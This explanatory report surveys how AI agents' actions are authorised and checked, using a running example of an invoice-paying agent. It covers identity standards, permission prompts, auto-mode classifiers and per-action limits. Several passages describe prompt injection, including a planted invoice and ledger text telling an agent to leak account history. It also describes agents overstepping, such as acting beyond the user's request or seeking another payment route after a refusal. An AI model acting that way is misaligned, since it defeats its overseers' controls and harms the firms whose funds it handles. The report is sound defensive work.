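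The invoice agent could give each helper £1,000, but then none of them could pay Harlow's £2,310, even with all £5,000 unspent. A shared budget avoids this, provided the helpers can't spend the same money at the same time. Suppose £3,000 remains when one helper wants to pay £2,310 and another £1,400. If both check the balance before either pays, both see enough money and pay, and the run goes £710 over its limit.

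Wei and Xiong prevent this with atomic reservations, where the system checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. After the first helper reserves £2,310, only £690 is left, so the second can't pay. If a helper gets no reply about whether its payment went through, the system should keep the money reserved until someone finds out, since the helper may otherwise pay twice.

The budget has to be tracked in one place that every payment passes through. An agent can add a spending limit to a token without contacting the server that issued it, but the token can't track what the other helpers have spent. The payment service also needs a way to group payments by run, and the sample token above has no field for that.

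### How MCP servers identify their callers

Many tool servers don't authenticate their callers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and found that 7,973 were live.

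| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so 40.55% isn't the share of businesses exposing their records. But one server let anyone who could connect to it query more than 5,000 records in a customer database meant for internal use. A fixed key keeps casual visitors out, but NIST points out that it doesn't prove who is using it.

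Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the servers that use OAuth and found 325 authentication flaws, with at least one in every server. The 119 weren't a random sample. The researchers began with 1,118 servers that let new programs register automatically, then removed duplicates and those they couldn't test, including 316 that were behind strict company access controls and may be better protected. The flaws they found were still serious enough to be given nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

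In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server used OAuth again to reach another service for the user. The server therefore has to pass the agent's identity on to that service too, and South found in 2025 that MCP hadn't fully standardised how its servers log in to these services.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 91.8%, did not use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues put the share at 69.55%, including servers with fixed keys. The two studies chose their servers differently, which may explain the gap. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's computer and required no authentication.

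MCP's short history may be part of the explanation. Its first version, released in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and the specification added OAuth the following March. Neither survey could include servers inside company networks, where an agent like the clerk's might do much of its work.

### NIST's project

NIST is working on practical guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked companies how agents should act "on behalf of" people and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict which actions it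 will need.

NIST planned to start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The clerk's agent would be in scope, but a customer's personal agent that contacts the firm would not. NIST considers the consumer case harder because a company has little control over such an agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and invites more. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) The page still lists a draft project description as future work, and the November listing calls the demonstration "planned". NIST intends to finish with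 a practice guide based on systems it has built in its laboratories, but nine months after the paper, firms had no such guide.

In the blog post, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST expects existing standards to provide the foundation.

### AAuth and the Agent Authenticator

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a larger departure from current practice. Hardt, who edited the OAuth standard, argues that OAuth gives programs no identity of their own. The identifier a program gets from Google isn't valid at GitHub, so a developer has to register the program with each service in advance. This is impractical for agents, which find new services while they work.

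With AAuth, every running agent has its own identifier and secret signing key. The agent signs each request, so a stolen token is useless by itself, and the service can check the signature even if it has never dealt with the agent before.

AAuth can also record the task, which the "act" token omits. The agent proposes a "mission", with a written description and a list of tools, and the user approves it through a "person server" that represents her. The person server logs the agent's later requests for access and compares them with the mission. For the invoice run, the mission might be to pay overdue invoices at the amounts in the ledger. If the agent asked the person server about the extra £180, the server could compare the payment with the mission, but a person or program would still have to judge whether the written description covers it.

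In three of AAuth's five access modes, the tokens the service receives identify the person but not the agent. The payment log would then name only the clerk, much as under impersonation, and an auditor would need the person server's records to find the agent. The proposal is also at an early stage. The September version is Hardt's individual draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, has not adopted it.

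*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes adapting passkeys for agents. A passkey is a secret key that stays on the user's device, often in secure hardware, and logs the user in to only one site. Each login normally requires a human gesture, so an agent can't use a passkey unattended. Ganesan would store the agent's keys in secure hardware controlled by a separate program, so the model can't access them.

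The clerk would use her own passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the services and actions she allows and when the permission ends. The separate program checks each request against the mandate before signing it, and sends the riskiest ones to her phone. If the agent starts a helper, the helper's mandate can't last longer than the agent's or allow more services or actions. That rule applies to each mandate separately, so the five helpers would still need a shared budget.

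The design should make stolen tokens much less useful. It protects less against prompt injection, since an attacker can still direct the agent to do anything the mandate allows without further approval. If the clerk's mandate permits supplier payments up to £5,000, the cleaning company's £4,800 falls within it. Ganesan has not yet built a full version or measured how well it works.

### Whether to extend OAuth or replace it

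Kalyanasundaram argues that developers should extend the standards companies already use, and invent something new only when those standards can't meet a requirement. Engineers have spent about twenty years finding and fixing faults in them, and a firm that already runs an authorisation server can add an "act" field more easily than it can replace every login. South adds that if each vendor builds its own identity system for agents, developers will have to connect to all of them, and each will have its own weaknesses.

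Hardt argues for something new mainly because agents cross between organisations. South partly agrees, finding that OAuth works well when one organisation controls the systems and the user is present, but may fall short when agents work across organisations or long after the request. Even Kalyanasundaram turns to newer technology for work between organisations, proposing credentials that an agent carries and that an unfamiliar organisation's system can verify.

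The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds. The clerk's firm runs both the login service and the payment service, so it can use token exchange now. If it waited for a new protocol, its logs would keep recording the wrong actor until then. Hardt's objection is strong when an agent discovers a new supplier's ordering system, because the agent has no prior registration there.

The proposals also mix the two approaches. Ganesan's design uses the agent's signed statement as the actor token in an ordinary token exchange. An April version of Hardt's draft, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), described AAuth as complementing OAuth "rather than replacing" it, but the September version includes a section on using AAuth as a drop-in replacement.

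Some readers of NIST's blog post rejected its plan to build on existing standards. One, from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, called for a new foundation based on cryptographic identifiers. Another wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". That is a fair criticism of OAuth, but a new identity system that only establishes who is acting has the same weakness. An agent with its own signing key would sign the request to pay the cleaning company as readily as the one to pay Harlow.

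## Asking a person to approve each action

An agent with a valid identity can still pay the wrong supplier. Many products therefore make the agent stop after preparing an action, such as a payment, until a person approves it. If the clerk had been at her desk at 20:16, with Harlow's email and the ledger in front of her, this would have restored much of the protection the firm lost when she stopped making payments herself.

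### How a permission prompt works

Before running a tool call, the harness can show it to a person and wait for her approval. If she refuses, the model chooses what to do next, as it does after any other refusal.

Few products ask about everything. Anthropic documents the order in which Claude Code checks a call when developers build it into their own software:

1. Checks that the developer has programmed can block the call.
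2. A deny rule blocks any call that matches it.
3. An ask rule sends a matching call for approval, even if a later step would have allowed it.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call or pass it to another model for review.
5. An allow rule approves any call that matches it. Some harmless calls, such as reading a file in the project folder, need no rule.
6. Anything left goes to the developer's own approval function, which can put the question to a person. If nothing approves the call, Claude Code denies it.

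The clerk's firm might allow the agent to read mail and the ledger, but require approval before it sends mail or creates a payment. Four of the six calls listed for the invoice run would go through without a prompt. The other two, at 17:42 and 20:16, would need approval from the clerk, who left at 17:05.

### What the approver sees

The prompt at 20:16 might show the payee (Harlow Paper), the amount (£2,310) and the invoice number. These details are all correct, but the clerk wouldn't see that the ledger has £2,130 unless a developer had included that figure in the prompt. A prompt for the cleaning company's false £4,800 would look just as ordinary.

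Programmers have a similar problem when they approve an agent's commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

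More information doesn't necessarily help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

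The prompt also has to come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks for approval after doing something irreversible is only notifying the user.

### When nobody answers

An unattended agent's developer has to decide in advance what silence means.

| If nobody answers | Result for the invoice run | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The agent stops, and Harlow and any remaining suppliers go unpaid | One doubtful payment holds up all the others |
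| Wait | The request stays open until the clerk comes in | The payment is late |
| Refuse and carry on | The agent leaves Harlow unpaid and works on the other invoices | The model may look for another way to pay |
| Proceed | The agent pays Harlow | The prompt protects the firm only when somebody is there |

When nobody answers an approval prompt, Claude Code mostly denies the command and carries on. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation gives the example of a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In the two modes that otherwise ask least, the terminal prompt for such a command has a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown, but if it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such commands without asking. Developers can also choose a mode that denies every call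 that would otherwise need a prompt.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. For the invoice run, refusing Harlow's payment and leaving the clerk a note seems a sensible way to do this, since it delays one payment instead of fourteen. The firm could also send the request to her phone, if she is willing to answer in the evening.

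A refusal blocks only the call the user was asked to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that products let people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may respond to a rejected create_payment call by trying the bank's website instead.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

When people are there to answer permission prompts, they nearly always approve them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

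The approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers were inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests were safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of them. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

Users' own accounts partly support the fatigue explanation. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people may be saving their attention for the requests that seem to need it.

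Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference. The clerk kept clicking "approve" because she was tired, but a product that learned from her clicks might treat them as evidence that she was happy to pay anyone.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command didn't run even if they did.

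Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, where a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may run.

| | Testers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Early in a session | About 17% | Did not vary with session length |
| After 50 or more earlier prompts | About 5% | Did not vary with session length |

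The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that the two tended to overlook the same ones. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, though it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers weren't risking their own code, and some may have assumed that the test environment was harmless. The drop after 50 prompts is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to make the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

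People did far better in a smaller experiment with different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

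It probably helped participants that they had only 18 decisions to make, that the prompts described each action in plain language, and that supervising the agent was their whole task. It probably also helped that more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in an entire session. The 59.6% may be too low, because most participants were content to let the agent call the airport and confirm a flight, which counted as overreach. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

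### Five dangerous commands

An 89% success rate sounds high, but it declines quickly over several attempts. Suppose an agent tries five dangerous commands during a long run, and that the outcome of each is independent of the others. The chance that at least one gets past the classifier is

1 − 0.89⁵ ≈ 0.44, or 44%.

For a person who stops 13.6% of them, it is

1 − 0.136⁵ ≈ 0.99995,

which is practically certain. Even with the 59.6% that Yan measured, at least one would get through 92% of the time.

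Most runs contain no dangerous commands, so these figures don't describe a typical run. The outcomes also may not be independent. If all five commands were alike and the classifier judged them the same way, the chance of any getting through would be only 11%. Still, a firm that runs agents every night will eventually have five dangerous commands, and it can't assume that the classifier will stop them all. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous ones.

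### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, reading files and editing the project's own code normally go ahead without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most calls to outside services go to the classifier. In the version that Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage made a yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking. A slower second stage then reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it also let a few more dangerous actions through.

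The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text. If such a classifier had reviewed the payment to Harlow, it would have received the clerk's request to "sort out the overdue supplier invoices" and a call to pay £2,310. It couldn't have checked that amount against the ledger or the emails, because both reached the agent as tool results.

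The classifier mainly judges what the user authorised. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. A rule like that might have saved the gym customer's place on the waiting list.

This is also where the classifier fails. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which agents had overstepped during its own employees' sessions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't clearly cover overwriting the project's history. With a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of five dangerous actions gets through is 61%. The sample is small, and Anthropic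 has since changed the classifier, so these rates are only approximate.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approval prompts helped. A model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

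When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and normally tries a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in such a run now keeps working without the blocked action.

### Reviewing plans

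People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code can write a plan and wait for approval before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Reviewing a few large decisions may therefore work better than reviewing many small ones. It would also suit the clerk, who was still at her desk at 17:02 and could have read a plan then.

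Many of the 39% may be ordinary revisions rather than dangers the user caught, though, because a Claude Code user rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning and explaining what to change. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of planning with coding agents, cites another system whose users approved 82% of plans, and notes that approval doesn't show how carefully someone read the plan. It also describes research participants who sometimes assumed an agent had followed its plan so that they could spend less effort reviewing its code.

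A plan also leaves out details that nobody knows yet. The clerk might have approved "pay the overdue invoices and query any differences" without knowing that one difference would be £180. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level parameter.

Further checks during the work could fill that gap. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took 13.54% less time than confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results cover speed and preference, not whether people would stop harmful actions more often.

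Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone will make people more careful. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then tended to say yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. People in every group reported feeling in control.

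### Approving less and interrupting more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

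Anthropic sees this as people supervising differently rather than losing interest. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because a programmer can test the code before releasing it, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier has already left the account by the time anyone checks.

Interrupting an agent also requires somebody to be there, and some products enforce this on sensitive sites. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examined 22 agent systems, describes a "watch mode" in which the user must directly supervise the agent while it works in places such as email or a financial website. The paper compares this to the rule that drivers of partly automated cars keep their hands on the wheel, and warns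 that people can still become complacent or distracted. With watch mode, the agent in the invoice run would do nothing sensitive after 17:05.

### Keeping approval for high-impact actions

Anthropic argues from its February findings that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. In their official guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prior human approval for high-impact actions rather than for every action. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records, where a mistake would do serious damage. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it.

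Anthropic and the agencies largely agree on the most serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such work. They differ more on who decides when to ask. The agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide, not the AI system. In auto mode, people write the rules, but a model judges whether each action falls under them. A firm can get closer to the agencies' advice by adding its own ask rules, which still produce a prompt in auto mode.

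Limiting approval to serious actions could make prompts rare enough that people read them. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible calls would prompt a person eight times per thousand calls. A model made the estimate by reading each call, and the share of irreversible calls would be much higher for an agent that pays suppliers.

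Every payment the clerk's firm makes is hard to reverse, so a rule requiring approval for hard-to-reverse actions would cover all 14 invoices. Thirteen routine approvals could easily train the clerk to approve the Harlow invoice without reading it. It would be better to ask her only about that invoice, but the software would first have to detect that £2,310 doesn't match the ledger.

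## Checking each action during the run

Per-action authorisation means deciding whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it, based on the call's parameters and the task. For example, software can easily detect that a payment of £2,310 doesn't match the expected £2,130 if it compares the two figures before the money leaves.

### The steps of a check

Suppose that at 17:00 the firm limits the run to paying overdue invoices at the amounts in the ledger. The check on the 20:16 payment would then work like this:

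1. The harness intercepts the call. The model has asked to pay Harlow Paper £2,310 for invoice 4502, and the harness holds the request instead of sending it.
2. The harness fixes the details. It works out everything that affects the result, such as which bank account "Harlow Paper" refers to, and allows no further changes.
3. It compares the request with the task's limits and with what the run has already done. Invoice 4502 is overdue and the agent hasn't paid it yet, but the ledger amount is £2,130.
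4. It decides whether to allow the payment, refuse it or ask a person. Here it leaves the payment for the clerk.
5. If she approves, it executes exactly the request it checked.
6. It records the request, the decision and the result.

The harness locks the details because a request can change between the check and the payment. If it checked the name "Harlow Paper" and looked up the bank account afterwards, someone who edited the supplier's record in between could redirect the money. Binding the agent's token to a secret key doesn't prevent this. Silverlock points out that the standard binding method covers a request's web address and type but not its contents, such as the amount.

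An action can also take effect long after the check. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change. The system would have to check the message again before sending it.

Silverlock recommends that the software enforcing the limits also record what the agent does, because text that misleads a model into taking an action can also make it misreport that action. The software should log reads and changes separately, since an agent that modified ten thousand records is a very different problem from one that only read them.

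### Where to put the check

A firm can check an action in the harness, on the network or in the service that receives the request.

| Place | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the tool, its parameters and the run's earlier calls | Calls that don't go through the harness, and side effects inside a tool |
| Network | The destination of each connection, including those made by programs the agent starts | The payee and amount, if the connection is encrypted |
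| Receiving service | The exact payment and the current state of the invoice | What the clerk asked for, and which emails the agent has read |

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a system could check an agent's actions. They find that a check close to the money or data is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but has less information about the agent's task and its reasons for the request.

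They recommend using several checks together. The payment service can confirm the approved amount for invoice 4502, while the harness can confirm that the clerk's request covered it. Silverlock adds that the harness and the network should be separate enough that a bug in one doesn't disable the other. Both still depend on the same record of the task's limits, so they should refuse requests if that record is unavailable.

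### The Agent Access Model

Silverlock's Agent Access Model sets a limit when a run starts and allows it only to shrink. A person first approves a template listing what a type of task may do. For each run, the system then works out

run's limit = template ∩ initiating user's authority ∩ agent's authority,

where ∩ keeps only the actions that all three allow. It also removes anything that the owners of the data forbid. To do more than this, the agent needs a newly authorised run.

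In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. It posts a summary to the team's chat channel and can open a support case with the processor if there is a problem.

1. The run starts with permission for these operations only, and for ten minutes.
2. The agent fetches the processor's report. The firm's policy classes the report as protected, so the harness doesn't show it to the model yet.
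3. The system removes the agent's access to the processor, including support cases. Every checkpoint must confirm the change before the harness releases the report.
4. The agent reads the ledgers. An attacker has planted text in one of them, telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to open the case. The harness refuses, because the run has already lost that permission, and the network would refuse a direct connection.
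6. The agent posts its summary, which can contain only a status and totals. It has no free-text field that could carry the account history.

The attack fails even though it deceives the model, because its route for sending data out was blocked before the model received the protected data. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, or through a summary format that allows too much information.

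The design suits this job because the finance team knows the agent won't need the processor again after fetching the report. But in the invoice run, the agent had to write to Harlow about a figure it had read in the ledger, which it couldn't have done if reading the ledger had cut off outside mail. A separate run could send the question, but the figure would keep its restrictions until someone with authority lifted them.

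Silverlock also doubts that anyone can yet build a complete system for agents that serve several people. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them in an answer to Bob. Limiting the agent to data that both may see prevents this but makes the agent less useful to Alice.

### Beyond Zero

Google's Beyond Zero, its proposed successor to BeyondCorp, also checks individual actions, but adds AI judgement to the fixed rules. Valente and Zalewski describe a "reasoning engine" that considers the user's job, the sensitivity of the data and whether the agent's action fits what the user wanted. It can allow an action, refuse it or challenge the user, for example by asking them to touch a security key.

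In their example, an agent called SalesGenie tries to open a strategy document in the firm's most confidential class. Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds because the agent and its user both have valid credentials and permission to read sales reports. Beyond Zero also checks the user's work assignments and recent activity. She works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to reach data unrelated to that work. The firm's policy requires a relevant work assignment for documents in this class, so she has to confirm that she intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the document. If she can't, and a slower analysis finds other suspicious activity, the system cuts off some or all of her access.

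A fixed rule makes the immediate decision in this example. The AI mainly prepares the facts the rule needs, by classifying documents and working out what each employee is assigned to do. Google does this in advance because analysing everything at the moment of access would take too long. But if the AI had classified the strategy document as routine, the rule wouldn't have applied.

A firm with overnight agents would also have to distinguish a user who fails a challenge from one who is asleep.

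Some engineers object to letting AI influence these decisions at all. Traditional access control gives the same answer to the same request, so engineers can test and audit it. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero: Google Publishes Successor to BeyondCorp* called non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". Google's fixed rules partly address this objection by setting a minimum that always applies. However, Valente and Zalewski expect that the AI could eventually waive some challenges when the risk seems low, in which case a misjudgement would remove a safeguard.

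Silverlock considers the two designs compatible. If a run's limit is already narrow, the reasoning engine has fewer actions to judge.

### Wei and Xiong's model

Wei and Xiong propose granting permission for specific effects, such as spending £2,130 on invoice 4502 or disclosing a summary to Alice, rather than for the use of a tool. The create_payment tool, for example, can be used to pay many suppliers.

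Before the run, a grant service issues a signed list of the effects that the task may have. Each receiving service also provides a signed statement, called an effect contract, of everything a particular call could cause. If C is the set of effects in the grant and κ(c) is the set of effects that call c could have, the system permits the agent's actions when all of these conditions hold:

- The estimated effects of the agent's whole plan are in C.
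- κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c, so no call could have an effect outside the grant.
- The agent has any approvals the grant requires, and the labels on the data allow it to go where the call would send it.
- Enough of the budget remains, and the system sets the money aside as part of the check.

The system checks each call again just before executing it, because the agent may have changed its plan or the service may have changed the tool. It refuses any call that has no effect contract.

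Wei and Xiong prove five results about this model, each of which depends on certain assumptions.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| An agent can't give a helper more authority than it has | Signed grants, which every checkpoint verifies |
| Text that the agent reads can't extend the grant | Grants travel separately from emails and documents, and every call passes a checkpoint |
| Everything that happens is within the grant | Every effect contract is complete, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
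| Agents that share a budget can't overspend it together | One ledger reserves money in a single step, blocks spending when it is unavailable, and doesn't count a retry as a new payment |
| Restrictions survive as a request moves between systems | Every system passes them on unchanged, and every effect passes a checkpoint |

The proofs are short because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, if effect contracts list everything that calls can cause, and the system allows only calls whose contracts fit the grant, then everything those calls cause must fit the grant. The results are useful mainly for identifying what a firm has to get right.

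Complete effect contracts are probably the hardest part. If a service's workings are hidden, people have to infer its effects from its documentation and past behaviour, and a mistake breaks the guarantee without warning.

The result about text gives some protection against prompt injection, but how much depends on the grant. A grant that lists the 14 invoices and their ledger amounts would stop the £4,800 payment to the cleaning company, but a grant that allows any supplier payment under £5,000 wouldn't.

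Wei and Xiong also require fresh human approval, and require that more than one person be involved, before anyone permits an irreversible effect such as a payment. The clerk could do this with a colleague for the 14 invoices before she left, but not for the extra £180, which the agent hadn't found yet.

### Who writes the limits

All three designs need somebody to decide what a task may do. Silverlock's templates keep this manageable for repeated work, because a firm writes one for each type of task instead of one for each run. The system can use its records to suggest removing permissions that successful runs never use or adding ones whose absence keeps causing failures. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission might be necessary in a rare emergency. Changes apply only to later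 runs.

For less predictable work, a model could write the limits. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google research system that writes them using the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the system can require the agent to read the transaction history first. The agent may then send money only to someone who paid the user that week, and only the amount they paid. A simple list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone.

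For the clerk's request, such a system could require the agent to read the ledger and then pay only the suppliers and amounts listed there as overdue. That would limit the agent to roughly the 14 payments she meant. But Tiffany and colleagues warn that a vague request can produce wide limits. The model might instead decide that amounts in suppliers' emails are acceptable.

A model used for this can also be attacked. Silverlock warns that when a system infers the user's intention from text, an attacker may be able to change the result by changing the text. Sapien reduces this risk by hiding emails and other outside material from the model while it writes the initial limits. That isn't always possible, because some requests refer to outside material. If a user asks an agent to complete everything on a to-do list, the system must read the list before it can decide what to allow, so anyone who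 can edit the list can influence the limits.

### Calls that avoid the check

A check in the harness, like a narrow tool, works only if the agent has no other route to the account. An agent that can write programs might contact the payment service directly. To prevent this, *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps credentials away from the agent and attaches them only after a gateway has approved a call. A program the agent wrote would then have no credentials to use.

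General-purpose tools are harder to control. When Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on long tasks, they turned off a tool that could run any Python program, because it would have let the agent do almost anything. This affected a handful of tasks. Turning off such a tool would make a coding agent much less useful, so a firm would instead need to run the agent's programs in an isolated environment and control their network connections.

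### Tests of similar systems

The three designs lack published measurements. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that Google's early internal versions have improved its detection of access abuse, but gives no figures and says data will follow in later papers. The available results come from research systems that also check individual tool calls, including Progent, whose results appear in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

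| System and test | Effect on attacks | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien, 97 short tasks | Ruled out 93–95% | Agents completed 1–5 fewer tasks |
| Sapien, 108 long tasks | Ruled out 65% | Success rate within 4% of an unrestricted agent's |
| Ali and colleagues' gateway, the same short tasks | Blocked 89% of those with side effects | Allowed every necessary call in 91 of the 97 tasks |
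| Progent, on AgentDojo | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion rate fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |

The short tasks come from AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used. The long tasks involve 32 applications, including GitHub and Google's office programs.

We shouldn't rank the systems by these figures, because the researchers measured different things. Tiffany and colleagues assumed an attacker already controlled the agent completely and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Ali and colleagues replayed the calls an attacker would want the agent to make, without running a live model, and couldn't judge 361 of their 949 combinations of task and attack. Progent's test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

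Sapien's results suggest that detailed limits matter most when an attack uses tools that the task also needs. On the short tasks, a list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87% of attacks. On the long tasks, the researchers designed attacks around each task's own tools, and the list ruled out only 32%, half as many as Sapien did. The invoice run resembles the long tasks because a fraudster would want the agent to use create_payment, which the task itself needs.

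Checking a call usually takes little time. In Ali and colleagues' fullest version, the median decision took about a tenth of a millisecond, excluding network delays. Writing the limits takes longer, and Sapien took 43 to 148 seconds per task on average, depending on the model and the test. That delay would hardly matter in a six-hour run but would annoy someone waiting for a quick answer. Some designs also slow the agent down during the run. *ToolFence* (2026) reports an average of 10.3 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent and 81.7 seconds for CaMeL, a system that separates planning from the handling of untrusted data.

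### When strict limits block useful work

In a small test on banking tasks, *aiAuthZ* (2026) allowed payments only to known payees. Agents completed 80% of normal tasks, down from 100%, because the rule blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. The rule also blocked seven calls that the attacker had tried to cause, but the two models, both from 2026, had already resisted every attack without it.

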